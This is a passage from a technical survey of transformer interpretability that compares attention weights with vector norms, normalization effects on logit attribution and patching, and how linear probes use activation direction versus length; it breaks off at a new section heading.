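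A year earlier, Kevin Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's heads give large weights to separators, commas and full stops. The contributions of these tokens were small when measured by length. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and ‖f(x)‖ was −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words, so for most words length does not systematically cancel the weight.

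These results support Clark and colleagues' idea that a head attends to the separator as a "no operation" when there is no useful information to collect. They refute the view that BERT gathers a lot of information from separators and punctuation. Clark and colleagues had already observed that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions, as expected if the vectors multiplied by those weights are short.

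BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and averaged each token's weight and norm over all heads. Rank correlated at 0.75 with ‖f(x)‖, so rarer words had longer vectors, but at only 0.06 with the weight. Without special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Rarer words therefore also get slightly higher weights, but the correlation with length is much stronger.

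### A test against human word alignments

None of this proves that lengths are a better guide than weights, because nobody knows the true contribution of a token in BERT. In translation, both can be checked against human judgments of which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer with five random seeds. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared the choice with human alignments. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent, where 0 is a perfect match.

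| English word to align | Weights, best layer | Lengths, best layer | Weights, average layer | Lengths, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word the model has just read | 29.8 | 25.0 | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word the model is about to write | 47.7 | 41.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Using vector lengths reduced the alignment error by 5 to 8 points in every comparison. With an error of 25.0, they did better than one standard alignment program, fast_align (28.4), but worse than another, GIZA++ (21.0). The improvement had much the same cause as in BERT. The marker at the end of the German sentence often received a large weight, but its vector was short, so measuring length removed many false matches.

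Length was less reliable for deciding which layer to trust. For the word just read, the layer with the longest contributions was the best one. But for the word about to be written, the layer with the longest contributions had an error rate of 83.0, far worse than the average layer. A long contribution evidently has some effect, but not necessarily the one the researcher is looking for.

### From one head to a whole layer

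A head's output is also only one of the vectors that make up a token's next activation. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the calculation to the rest of the attention block. BERT adds the attention output to the token's existing activation and then applies LayerNorm to the sum. LayerNorm can be split between the vectors in that sum. If y = y₁ + y₂ + …, then

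LayerNorm(y) = γ ⊙ (y₁ − m₁) / s + γ ⊙ (y₂ − m₂) / s + … + β,

where mⱼ is the mean of the coordinates of yⱼ and s is the standard deviation of the coordinates of the whole sum.

Kobayashi and colleagues used this to measure how much of a token's new activation comes from other tokens. Their context-mixing ratio is

‖contribution of other tokens‖ / (‖contribution of other tokens‖ + ‖contribution of the token itself‖).

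| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the attention contributions | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with half the total assigned to the existing activation | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, including the existing activation | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, including the existing activation and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

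Less than a fifth of a token's activation comes from its context when the calculation includes the whole block, but almost all of it appears to when the calculation uses attention weights alone. The share also varied with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large. In the middle and later layers, it was higher for masked words, which BERT has to guess from their context (19 to 30%), than for tokens overall (15 to 20%). Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that these low shares explain why other researchers could delete or flatten many attention patterns with little loss of performance.

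A small share per layer can still add up. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 blocks preserved 81% of the previous content, only 8% of the original would remain at the end. The ratio may also underestimate the role of context, because the existing activation contains the large offset that BERT's tokens share, which counts as preserved content but carries no information about the token. Suppose the activation has length 10, with a component of length 9 along a direction common to all tokens. The part specific to the token then has length √(100 − 81), or about 4.4. A context contribution of length 2.5 at right angles to the offset makes up 20% by the formula above, but 36% without the offset.

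*GlobEnc*, from 2022, took the calculation on to the end of the layer, including the second residual connection and LayerNorm. *GlobEnc* (2022) left out the MLP itself, because an MLP's activation function does not split into a sum: g(a₁ + a₂) is generally different from g(a₁) + g(a₂). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, filled this gap with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual input. For a neuron with total input S = a₁ + a₂ + …, where aⱼ comes from token j, and an activation function with g(0) = 0, the method reduces to a simple rule. Token j receives

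aⱼ g(S) / S,

so the tokens share the neuron's output in proportion to their inputs.

The team applied this to 11 BERT and RoBERTa models and to small versions of GPT-2 and OPT. An MLP works on each token separately, but its input already mixes several tokens, so it can strengthen some tokens' contributions and weaken others. In BERT and GPT-2, the MLPs often strengthened links between pieces of the same word and between words that form a fixed expression. How often two word pieces occur together in text did not explain which links were strengthened, with correlations of only 0.06 to 0.14 in BERT. Much of the change then disappeared. In most layers, the activation that bypasses the MLP was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding the two diluted the change, and the next normalization reversed more of it.

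### Vector lengths at attention sinks

Attention sinks in newer models are a counterpart to BERT's separators. They form because normalization turns tokens with massive activations into nearly constant vectors. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared vector lengths in LLaMA3-8B. From an early layer on, the first token's activation was far longer than those of other tokens, but its key and value vectors were much shorter than theirs. The keys and values can be shorter because they are computed after normalization removes the activation's great length. The weight matrices then shrink this vector more than others.

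A sink attracts attention through the direction of its key, even though the key is short. A shorter key gives a smaller dot product with a query at the same angle, and the product of the key and query lengths was comparatively small for the sink. But the cosine between them was so high that the sink's score still exceeded those of other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same arrangement in a plot of keys and queries, where the sink's keys lay closest to the queries of ordinary tokens.

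Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. When the input was one token repeated 64 times, no head did. All positions then have identical activations, including the massive values, so attention spreads over all of them.

A sink can also form partway through the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens whose activations, keys and values are ordinary up to layer 22, after which the activations become very long and the keys and values shrink, much like those of the first token. Because the tokens are the same before and after, the change is unlikely to reflect something peculiar to the first position. Not all models have such late sinks.

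A short value vector limits what a sink can do. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which deals with language models that generate text by gradual refinement, derives the limit from the triangle inequality:

‖α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …‖ ≤ α₁‖v₁‖ + α₂‖v₂‖ + …

If a head puts 95% of its attention on a sink token whose value vector has norm 0.1, and the rest on values of norm 2, its output has a norm of at most 0.195. Without the sink, the norm could reach 2. The sink therefore keeps the next activation close to the current one, which is the "no operation" proposed for BERT.

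### Can researchers still use attention weights?

For tokens other than the sink, weights may be a reasonable approximation. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that these tokens' value vectors have nearly constant length within a head. If so, removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 should give roughly the same shares as measuring the lengths of the weighted value vectors.

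In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about GPT-2. They plotted half a million tokens from each of two model sizes and found many that received little attention but had very long value vectors. In their example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of norm 20 gives a contribution of length 2, twice that of a vector of norm 1 that receives all the attention. But their plots combine all heads and layers. Each head computes its own weighted sum, so a long value in one head does not compete with a short value in another, and the plots cannot show how often value lengths change the ranking of tokens by contribution within a head. They also trained a GPT-2 model whose value vectors all had the same length, and it learned about as well as an ordinary one, so uneven value lengths are apparently unnecessary, even though trained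 models tend to develop them.

Sinks also differ in how much they affect a head's output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a sink with a long value vector can dominate that output at many positions. To find out whether a particular sink matters, one has to measure its effect in the head concerned.

### When length is the wrong measure

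Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that a sink vector can be important even when it is short. They studied models that process video, audio and text together, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. Most tokens attend strongly to the sink, so its value adds nearly the same bias vector to all of them. Because this small bias has the same direction at every position, it could affect the model more than expected from its length.

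Their experiments support this only in part. They removed heads one at a time and tested whether sounds led the model to report things that were not in the video. Removing one head with a sink score above 0.75 raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, but removing another such head lowered it by 3.4, so not all sink-heavy heads are redundant. The drop need not come from losing the sink's value, however, because a head that usually attends to the sink may be useful on the few tokens where it attends to something else.

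Yoo and colleagues also set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. On a set of questions about everyday videos, accuracy fell from 54% to 49% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 52% to 38% in another model. They conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information, but the "no operation" account predicts the same drop. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so the attention that left the sink went to tokens with longer vectors, and heads that should have done nothing added unwanted content. Their better evidence is that turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector, without changing the outputs' length, raised accuracy on three tests by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The gains are small, and rotations towards random directions would be the natural comparison.

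Length can also overstate a contribution. Suppose three tokens contribute (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1). The first two account for 91% of the three vectors' combined length, but they cancel, so the total is just the third vector. One could instead project each contribution onto the total, which gives the tokens shares of 0, 0 and 1. The rule for neurons described above can also give large scores to inputs that nearly cancel. If two tokens contribute inputs of 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with a GELU activation, its output is only about 0.05, but the tokens receive scores of 2.7 and −2.65.

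A contribution that isn't canceled in the sum can still have little effect if the next layer is barely sensitive to its direction. In their MLP study, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the MLPs' outputs had extreme values in a few coordinates, and that the gain of the following normalization tended to be small in those coordinates. When they ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest gains, the MLPs' average effect on the ranking of contributions dropped from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2 and from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT, where 0 means no change. Most of the apparent effect of GPT-2's MLPs therefore came from a few outlier coordinates that the normalization greatly weakens before the next layer.

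### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution avoids these problems by measuring each contribution along a direction that certainly matters, the one that raises the logit of a chosen output token. Let r be an activation after the last layer, c the part of r that one component wrote, and u the chosen token's row of the output matrix, with the normalization gain folded in. For a model with RMSNorm, the logit is

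r · u / s(r), with s(r) = ‖r‖ / √d.

The method gives the component a score of c · u / s(r). These scores add up to the logit, and contributions that cancel in the residual stream also cancel in the total.

The weak point is s(r), because the component helped to determine that length too. Researchers hold the scale at its observed value, which they call freezing it. If the component were really absent, the scale would be s(r − c), and the logit would change by

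r · u / s(r) − (r − c) · u / s(r − c).

This is the component's direct effect. Subtracting it from the credit c · u / s(r) gives the error,

(r − c) · u × (1 / s(r − c) − 1 / s(r)).

The error is the logit from the rest of the stream multiplied by a change in scale. The component's own credit is not part of this product, so a component with a small credit can still have a large error. For example, suppose a head contributes 0.2 to a logit, the rest of the stream contributes 15, and removing the head would shorten the activation by 2%. Without the head, the other contributions would grow to 15 / 0.98, or about 15.3, so the logit would rise from 15.2 to 15.3. The head's direct effect is therefore about −0.1, although its attribution is +0.2.

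Baroni and colleagues measured how large such errors are. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the attribution and the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute error was 49% of the average absolute direct effect. It was 58% in a copy they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and 0% in a copy they had retrained without LayerNorm's division. The ordinary fine-tuned copy shows that further training alone does not remove the error.

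The zero follows from the algebra because, without the division, the logit is a plain sum and the two quantities are identical. The 49% is the informative figure, but it has two limitations. First, it concerns the logit of a single token, and a change of scale can shift the logits of all tokens together, which does not affect the predicted probabilities. Many researchers study the difference between two logits instead. In that case u becomes the difference between two rows, the common shift cancels, and the error may be smaller. Second, the direct effect measures what would happen without this component, whereas the attribution is the component's part of the observed logit, so the direct effect is not simply the true value that the attribution fails to reach. Direct effects generally do not add up to the logit.

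Researchers can calculate the direct effect exactly by subtracting c from the final activation and repeating the normalization and output multiplication, without rerunning any earlier layer. Neither measure includes the component's effects through later layers. To measure those, researchers have to change the component's output and run the rest of the network.

### Is normalization to blame?

Interpretability researchers dislike normalization for several reasons, including the frozen scale. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, gives two others. The division makes it hard to split a network into separate paths, since every component affects the scale for all the others, and researchers did not know whether LayerNorm performs an important computation of its own. Heimersheim therefore built the first LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Small. Previously, the only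 available language models without LayerNorm were tiny.

Replacing the scale with a fixed average in all layers at once damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning could not repair it. Removing the scale step by step worked. At first, the opening token had a separate average because its norm is much larger. After about 500 million tokens of retraining, the best model had a prediction loss of 3.00 on text like its training data, compared with 2.97 for a normally fine-tuned copy. On a broader collection of text the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

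Heimersheim concludes that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behaviour, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that a network can learn to work without a variable scale. The original network may still depend on it, and the 49% error suggests that individual heads in GPT-2 Small noticeably affect the scale.

The later models from Baroni and colleagues also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rises from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, which fits the finding that attention sinks depend more on direction than on length. A finding about a retrained model may not hold for the original, so researchers need to check it there.

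### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

Attribution patching was a good test of how much of the blame normalization deserves. It approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and observes how the output changes. Doing this for every layer and token requires a separate run each time. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one gradient:

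estimated effect = gradient · (activation from the first prompt − activation from the second).

LayerNorm should make this estimate worse, because its gradient is zero along the activation's own direction. Neel Nanda, who proposed the method, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real activation patching in GPT-2 Small, a normally fine-tuned copy and a version without LayerNorm. On 480 prompts that test whether a model can name the right one of two people, they patched the residual stream before each layer, where the estimates are known to be poor. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. Averaged across layers, the error was 0.026 higher than in the fine-tuned copy, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

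Baroni and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the network's other nonlinear parts. Attention alone can produce a large error. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 5 higher than the second's. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.993. If patching reverses the scores, that weight falls to 0.007, a change of −0.99. The gradient at the starting point is only about 0.0066, so multiplying it by the change of −10 in the score difference gives an estimate of −0.07. Gradient estimates are accurate only for small changes, and copying a whole activation often causes a change as large as this one.

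Removing normalization may also have made other parts of the network behave less linearly. In the original network, activations that differ only in length produce the same queries and keys. Without normalization, doubling the activations' lengths can quadruple the attention scores, since both the query and the key double. This could have offset any gain from removing LayerNorm. The comparison also covers only one small model and one task.

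Normalization therefore causes the whole gap between direct logit attribution and the direct effect, but it does not seem to be the main reason attribution patching fails. Researchers who want better gradient estimates will probably gain more by taking several smaller steps between the two activations, as integrated gradients do, or by checking the most important results with real patching.

### What a frozen scale hides

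The confidence neurons described in the first section are an extreme case of what direct logit attribution misses. Their attribution scores are about the same for every token, so they nearly cancel when two tokens are compared. These neurons affect the output mainly by lengthening the final activation, but direct logit attribution holds the normalization scale fixed, so it counts that effect as exactly zero.

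Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium made these neurons ineffective, but ordinary fine-tuning also weakened their effect, which Baroni and colleagues suspect was due to their training settings. They also measured how overconfident the model without LayerNorm was. The entropy of its output, which is lower when a model is more certain, averaged 2.53, against 2.86 for the original model. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034. For the original model, the paper prints 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so 0.019 was presumably intended.

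Overconfidence on unfamiliar text can become serious in the largest model, GPT-2 XL. Without LayerNorm, its average loss on a broad text collection was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. A very small number of sequences caused this difference, and the median losses were 1.09 and 1.01. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences containing tokens absent from the retraining data, the average loss fell to 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original. Normalization thus contributes little to predictions on ordinary text, but it limits how extreme the logits become on a few unusual inputs.

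## Does a probe read a concept from direction or from length?

Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. When a linear probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property as a direction. But a probe trained on raw activations also receives their lengths, and the scale of each coordinate affects how easily the probe can use that coordinate.

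The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns an activation x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b))).

Training chooses the weights w and the bias b to predict the labels of known examples while keeping a penalty, λ‖w‖², small. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels were random.

The penalty makes the probe rely more on coordinates with large values. Suppose one coordinate differs by 0.2 between true and false statements and another by 20. To separate the classes by 4 points of score, the probe needs a weight of 20 if it uses only the first coordinate, but 0.2 if it uses only the second. The squared weights are 400 and 0.04, so the penalty is 10,000 times as large for the first coordinate, even if that coordinate separates the classes more reliably. Standardization removes this difference. *Probing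 and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, standardizes activations before fitting a probe with λ = 10, a setting taken from an earlier deception detector.

On raw activations, the same L2 penalty coefficient λ can restrain a probe much more in one model than in another. If all activations are multiplied by c, the probe can make the same predictions with its weights divided by c, which divides the penalty by c². Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A given λ therefore restrains a probe on Gemma at least 400,000 times less than one on Llama, so they set λ as a multiple of each model's variance.

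Whether a linear probe can use length depends on anisotropy. The probe's score, w · x, scales with the length of the activation x but has no separate term for it. If activations point evenly in all directions, no choice of w makes the score a measure of length. If they lean towards a common direction, longer activations tend to have a larger component along it, and the probe can use that component to estimate length.

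### Replacing length or direction with noise

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested direction and length separately. To destroy direction, they replaced each vector with random numbers and rescaled the result to the original length. To destroy length, they kept the direction and gave the vector a random length. They then retrained the probe, a small neural network, on the altered vectors and repeated this 50 times for each condition.

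They represented each sentence as a single vector by averaging either the GloVe vectors of its words or the activations in BERT's last layer. The ten tasks ranged from predicting the tense of the main verb to spotting sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

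The table lists the tasks on which they concluded that length carried information. On these tasks, the probe still did better than chance when they randomized the vectors' directions, but fell to chance when they also randomized the lengths.

| Vectors | Property to predict | Unchanged | Random length | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Sentence length | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 |
| GloVe | Sequence of top-level phrases | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 |
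| GloVe | Depth of the syntax tree | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 |
| GloVe | Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.504 |
| BERT | Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
| BERT | A noun or verb replaced | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |
| BERT | Sequence of top-level phrases | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |

The probe made weak predictions from length alone, but did almost as well with direction alone as with the unchanged vector. In BERT, randomizing the lengths lowered the score by less than 0.005 on every task.

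However, the method probably understates how much information length contains. In BERT, sentences with swapped words tended to have shorter vectors, and the correlation between length and label was −0.32. If the two classes are equally large and their lengths follow normal distributions with the same spread, a simple threshold on length would reach an AUC of about 0.69, well above the 0.556 in the table. For replaced words, the correlation of −0.23 implies an AUC of about 0.63, almost as high as the score for the unchanged vector. The probe did worse because it was trained on 768 random coordinates rather than on the length itself, which gave it a lot of noise to fit.

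In GloVe, the length of a sentence's vector carries information about sentence length because averaging word vectors gives longer sentences shorter vectors. Mitra and Kumar described the same effect for mean-pooled cosine similarity, and Klubička and Kelleher cite earlier work with a similar explanation. Klubička and Kelleher also describe vector length as a separate container in which the two models store information. That can't be right for sentence length in GloVe, because its word vectors are fixed and cannot depend on the sentence around them. The averaging effect does not explain the result for syntax trees, since sentences with deeper trees had longer GloVe averages.

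Averaging may also explain the BERT results. BERT's last layer ends with a LayerNorm, which makes token lengths much more even, so the length of an average depends mostly on how well the tokens' directions agree. For example, two vectors of length 10 average to length 10 if they point the same way, but to 7.1 if they are perpendicular. A word that doesn't fit its sentence could reduce this agreement and shorten the average, in which case the length of the sentence vector would reflect the directions of the token vectors. Klubička and Kelleher suggest instead that BERT's attention gives shorter vectors to less informative words. Repeating the test on single tokens would help to decide between the two explanations.

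In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, a follow-up study, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) tried to extend the pattern to idioms but failed. They expected idioms to behave like misplaced words, because an idiomatic "spill the beans" also fits oddly with the words around it. Using 1,205 sentences, they probed for whether a phrase was idiomatic or literal, and tested the probe on phrases it had not seen in training. The probe scored 0.75 on unchanged GloVe vectors and 0.84 on unchanged BERT vectors, but 0.50 on both when the vectors had random directions. They leave the role of length open, partly because they found problems with the dataset.

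### Direction and length in seven language models

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) ran a more direct comparison on newer models. They trained one linear probe on raw activations, one on the same activations scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone, which is a single number. They used four datasets and seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows each probe's accuracy averaged over the seven models.

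| Dataset | Concept | Raw activation | Length 1 | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |

Scaling the vectors to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The probes that used only length scored between 45% and 58%.

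In six of the models, rescaling hardly changed the activations. At three quarters of the network's depth, activation lengths at the last prompt token had a standard deviation of only 6 to 9% of the mean. The match between raw and rescaled results is therefore weaker evidence for these models than for Gemma-2-9B, where the standard deviation was 53% of the mean. Gemma-2-9B's probes were less accurate overall, at 58 to 75% on raw activations, but rescaling also changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. So even large differences in length need not be related to the concept.

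The results do not rule out a weak signal in length. Some length-only probes scored well below 50%, which suggests that chance can shift these accuracies by several points. On TruthfulQA, all seven length-only probes scored above 50%, with Qwen2.5-7B highest at 57.9%. This could be a small real effect or the result of an imbalance between the two kinds of answer.

Klubička and Kelleher showed that vector length can contain some linguistic information, while Aparin and Gaintseva showed that their concepts do not depend on it. Both results can be right because the studies tested different properties and different vectors. Sentence length and misplaced words can affect the length of an averaged vector even if truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity do not. In both studies, direction was nearly sufficient on every task.

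### What a norm-only baseline can establish

A probe trained on length alone is a control that is easy to run. If it matches the full probe, the full probe may have detected only activation length. The two classes may differ in activation length for a trivial reason, such as how many tokens they contain or how often they include a first token with a massive activation. If the length-only probe stays at chance, a simple length difference cannot explain the full probe's success. However, a linear probe on one number can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a property that makes some activations unusually long and others unusually short.

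Neither result shows whether the model uses length. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. A norm-only probe tests only decoding. Length could predict a property perfectly and still have no influence on the output, because the next layer's normalization removes it. To test its influence, one would have to give activations of one class the lengths of the other, keep their directions fixed and see whether the output changes.

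Conversely, a model can depend on length even if length carries no information about the concept, as GPT-2 does with its confidence neurons. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that length matters for fluency when they steered their models, which a later section covers.

### Features that take up little variance

Activations vary more along some directions than others. Researchers often keep only the top few principal components, the directions with the most variance, to plot activations or simplify a model. This assumes that important features vary a lot.

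Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested the assumption in networks whose task they knew exactly. They trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was what value a particular input had, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The inputs were independent, and the network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

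The output layer read both features linearly from the previous layer's activations. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those activations, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible separation for the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's outputs for the easy feature were still perfectly accurate, but its outputs for the hard one were no better than chance. They had to keep at least four components to get above chance on the hard feature.

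They also checked that the weak feature was not a by-product. They computed the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every test item, and it did not affect the other answer unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected if it takes up less space.

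Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest seems to come from the many ways to compute a complicated feature, which spread its variance over several intermediate patterns. When they counted all patterns in the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. A feature present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half.

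The bias towards simple features is common but not universal. Transformers trained on artificial languages showed it near the output, but in their encoders some structural features took up more variance than simple ones. In ResNets trained on images of single objects, shape took up more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The small networks ended training with a slight bias towards the hard feature when they were trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

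A linear probe with a weak penalty can find a low-variance feature that doesn't show up in a plot of principal components. This is how Li and Subramani's probes could identify grammatical form even in layers dominated by a single component. But probes can inherit the bias when two features predict the same label. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the small network's activations, with labels that depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. The more reliably both features predicted the label, the more the classifiers relied on the easy one. A truth probe could likewise end up detecting something simpler that accompanies truth in its training data.

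### Two ways to find a concept's direction

Many researchers skip logistic regression and subtract the average activation without the concept, μ₀, from the average with it, μ₁. This gives the difference of means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. It requires no training and has no penalty to set. It also ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The covariance-corrected version, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, takes this into account:

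w = Σ⁻¹ δ,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. This is equivalent to whitening the activations with Σ and then taking the difference of means. As *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes, the plain difference is the special case in which the activations vary equally in every direction.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second reflects the topic, is unrelated to truth, and has a standard deviation of 20. With 100 statements in each class, the sample averages of the second coordinate will typically differ by about 2.8 by chance. If they differ by 2, the difference of means is (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from the first coordinate. The correction divides each entry by its variance and gives (2, 0.005), which points almost exactly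 along the first coordinate.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. If a probe's scores are normally distributed within each class, then

AUC = Φ(s / √2), with s = w · δ / √(wᵀ Σ w),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new statements, the accidental difference in topic disappears, so the true δ is (2, 0). The plain difference of means then has s = 2/√401, or 0.1, and an AUC of 0.53. The corrected probe has s = 2 and an AUC of 0.92.

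Now suppose that the difference in the second coordinate is real, because the model represents truth along the diagonal and topic along the second coordinate. The AUCs hardly change, at 0.56 and 0.92. But (2, 2) is now the direction in which the model's activations move when a statement becomes true, and the corrected probe points elsewhere to avoid interference from topic. The best direction for detecting a concept can therefore differ from the one along which the model represents it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a similar picture in *The Geometry of Truth* to argue that logistic regression can miss a concept's direction even when it classifies well.

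### How much does the correction matter for truth?

Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect on answers from TruthfulQA and on positive and negative reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They had fewer examples than coordinates, so Σ had no inverse. They therefore used

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a smaller one corrects more strongly. Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate. At that setting the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 over both concepts and all three models, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. In Gemma, the difference of means contained a large component that helped neither detection nor steering, much like the topic coordinate in the example.

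The test answers came from the same dataset as the training answers, which favours the correction because Σ describes the variation in that dataset. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. They used the plain difference when, for example, they trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish translations. The plain difference generalized about as well as logistic regression in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, but did worse in 7B.

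Marks and Tegmark also added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "true", on a scale where 0 means no shift and 1 means the same output as for true statements. With probes trained on statements about cities, the plain difference in means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, against 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

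Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. For logistic regression, the resulting vector is the projection of the difference of means, δ, onto the probe's direction, which is shorter than δ unless the two are parallel. At an angle of 70 degrees, the added vector would be only about a third as long as δ.

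Sadeghi and Becker controlled for such differences by comparing directions at strengths that changed predictions on unrelated text by the same KL divergence. For truthfulness, the strongly corrected direction still had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the plain difference, so the plain difference's advantage does not come from vector length alone. But this advantage can depend on the prompt. When they removed an instruction from Gemma's prompt, the corrected direction had 1.3 times the effect of the plain difference, mainly because the plain difference had become much weaker.

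Some researchers now use both directions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model computes the plain difference of means, and it uses the corrected direction only to measure accuracy. It computes the correction using only the top 200 principal components, which could discard features with little variance. The stated reason is that the activations have more coordinates than training examples, but the paper lists only 2,304 coordinates for 10,000 examples.

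Covariance also affects comparisons between probes. In the example above, the plain and corrected directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but their scores on new statements have a correlation of only about 0.1, because topic dominates one and barely affects the other. Ying and colleagues therefore replace cosine similarity with

uᵀ C v / √((uᵀ C u)(vᵀ C v)),

where u and v are the two probes' weights and C is the covariance of all activations in the test dataset. This is the correlation between the probes' scores.

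Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on ten truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each probe on the others. The correlation between a probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the test dataset explained 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 44%. Two truth probes can therefore have low cosine similarity and still rank statements in almost the same order. The 98% fell to 79% when the reference probe was a plain difference of means. The measure also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, so it helps to explain why a truth probe transfers but can't predict whether one will transfer to unlabelled data.

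## Do sparse autoencoders find content or size?

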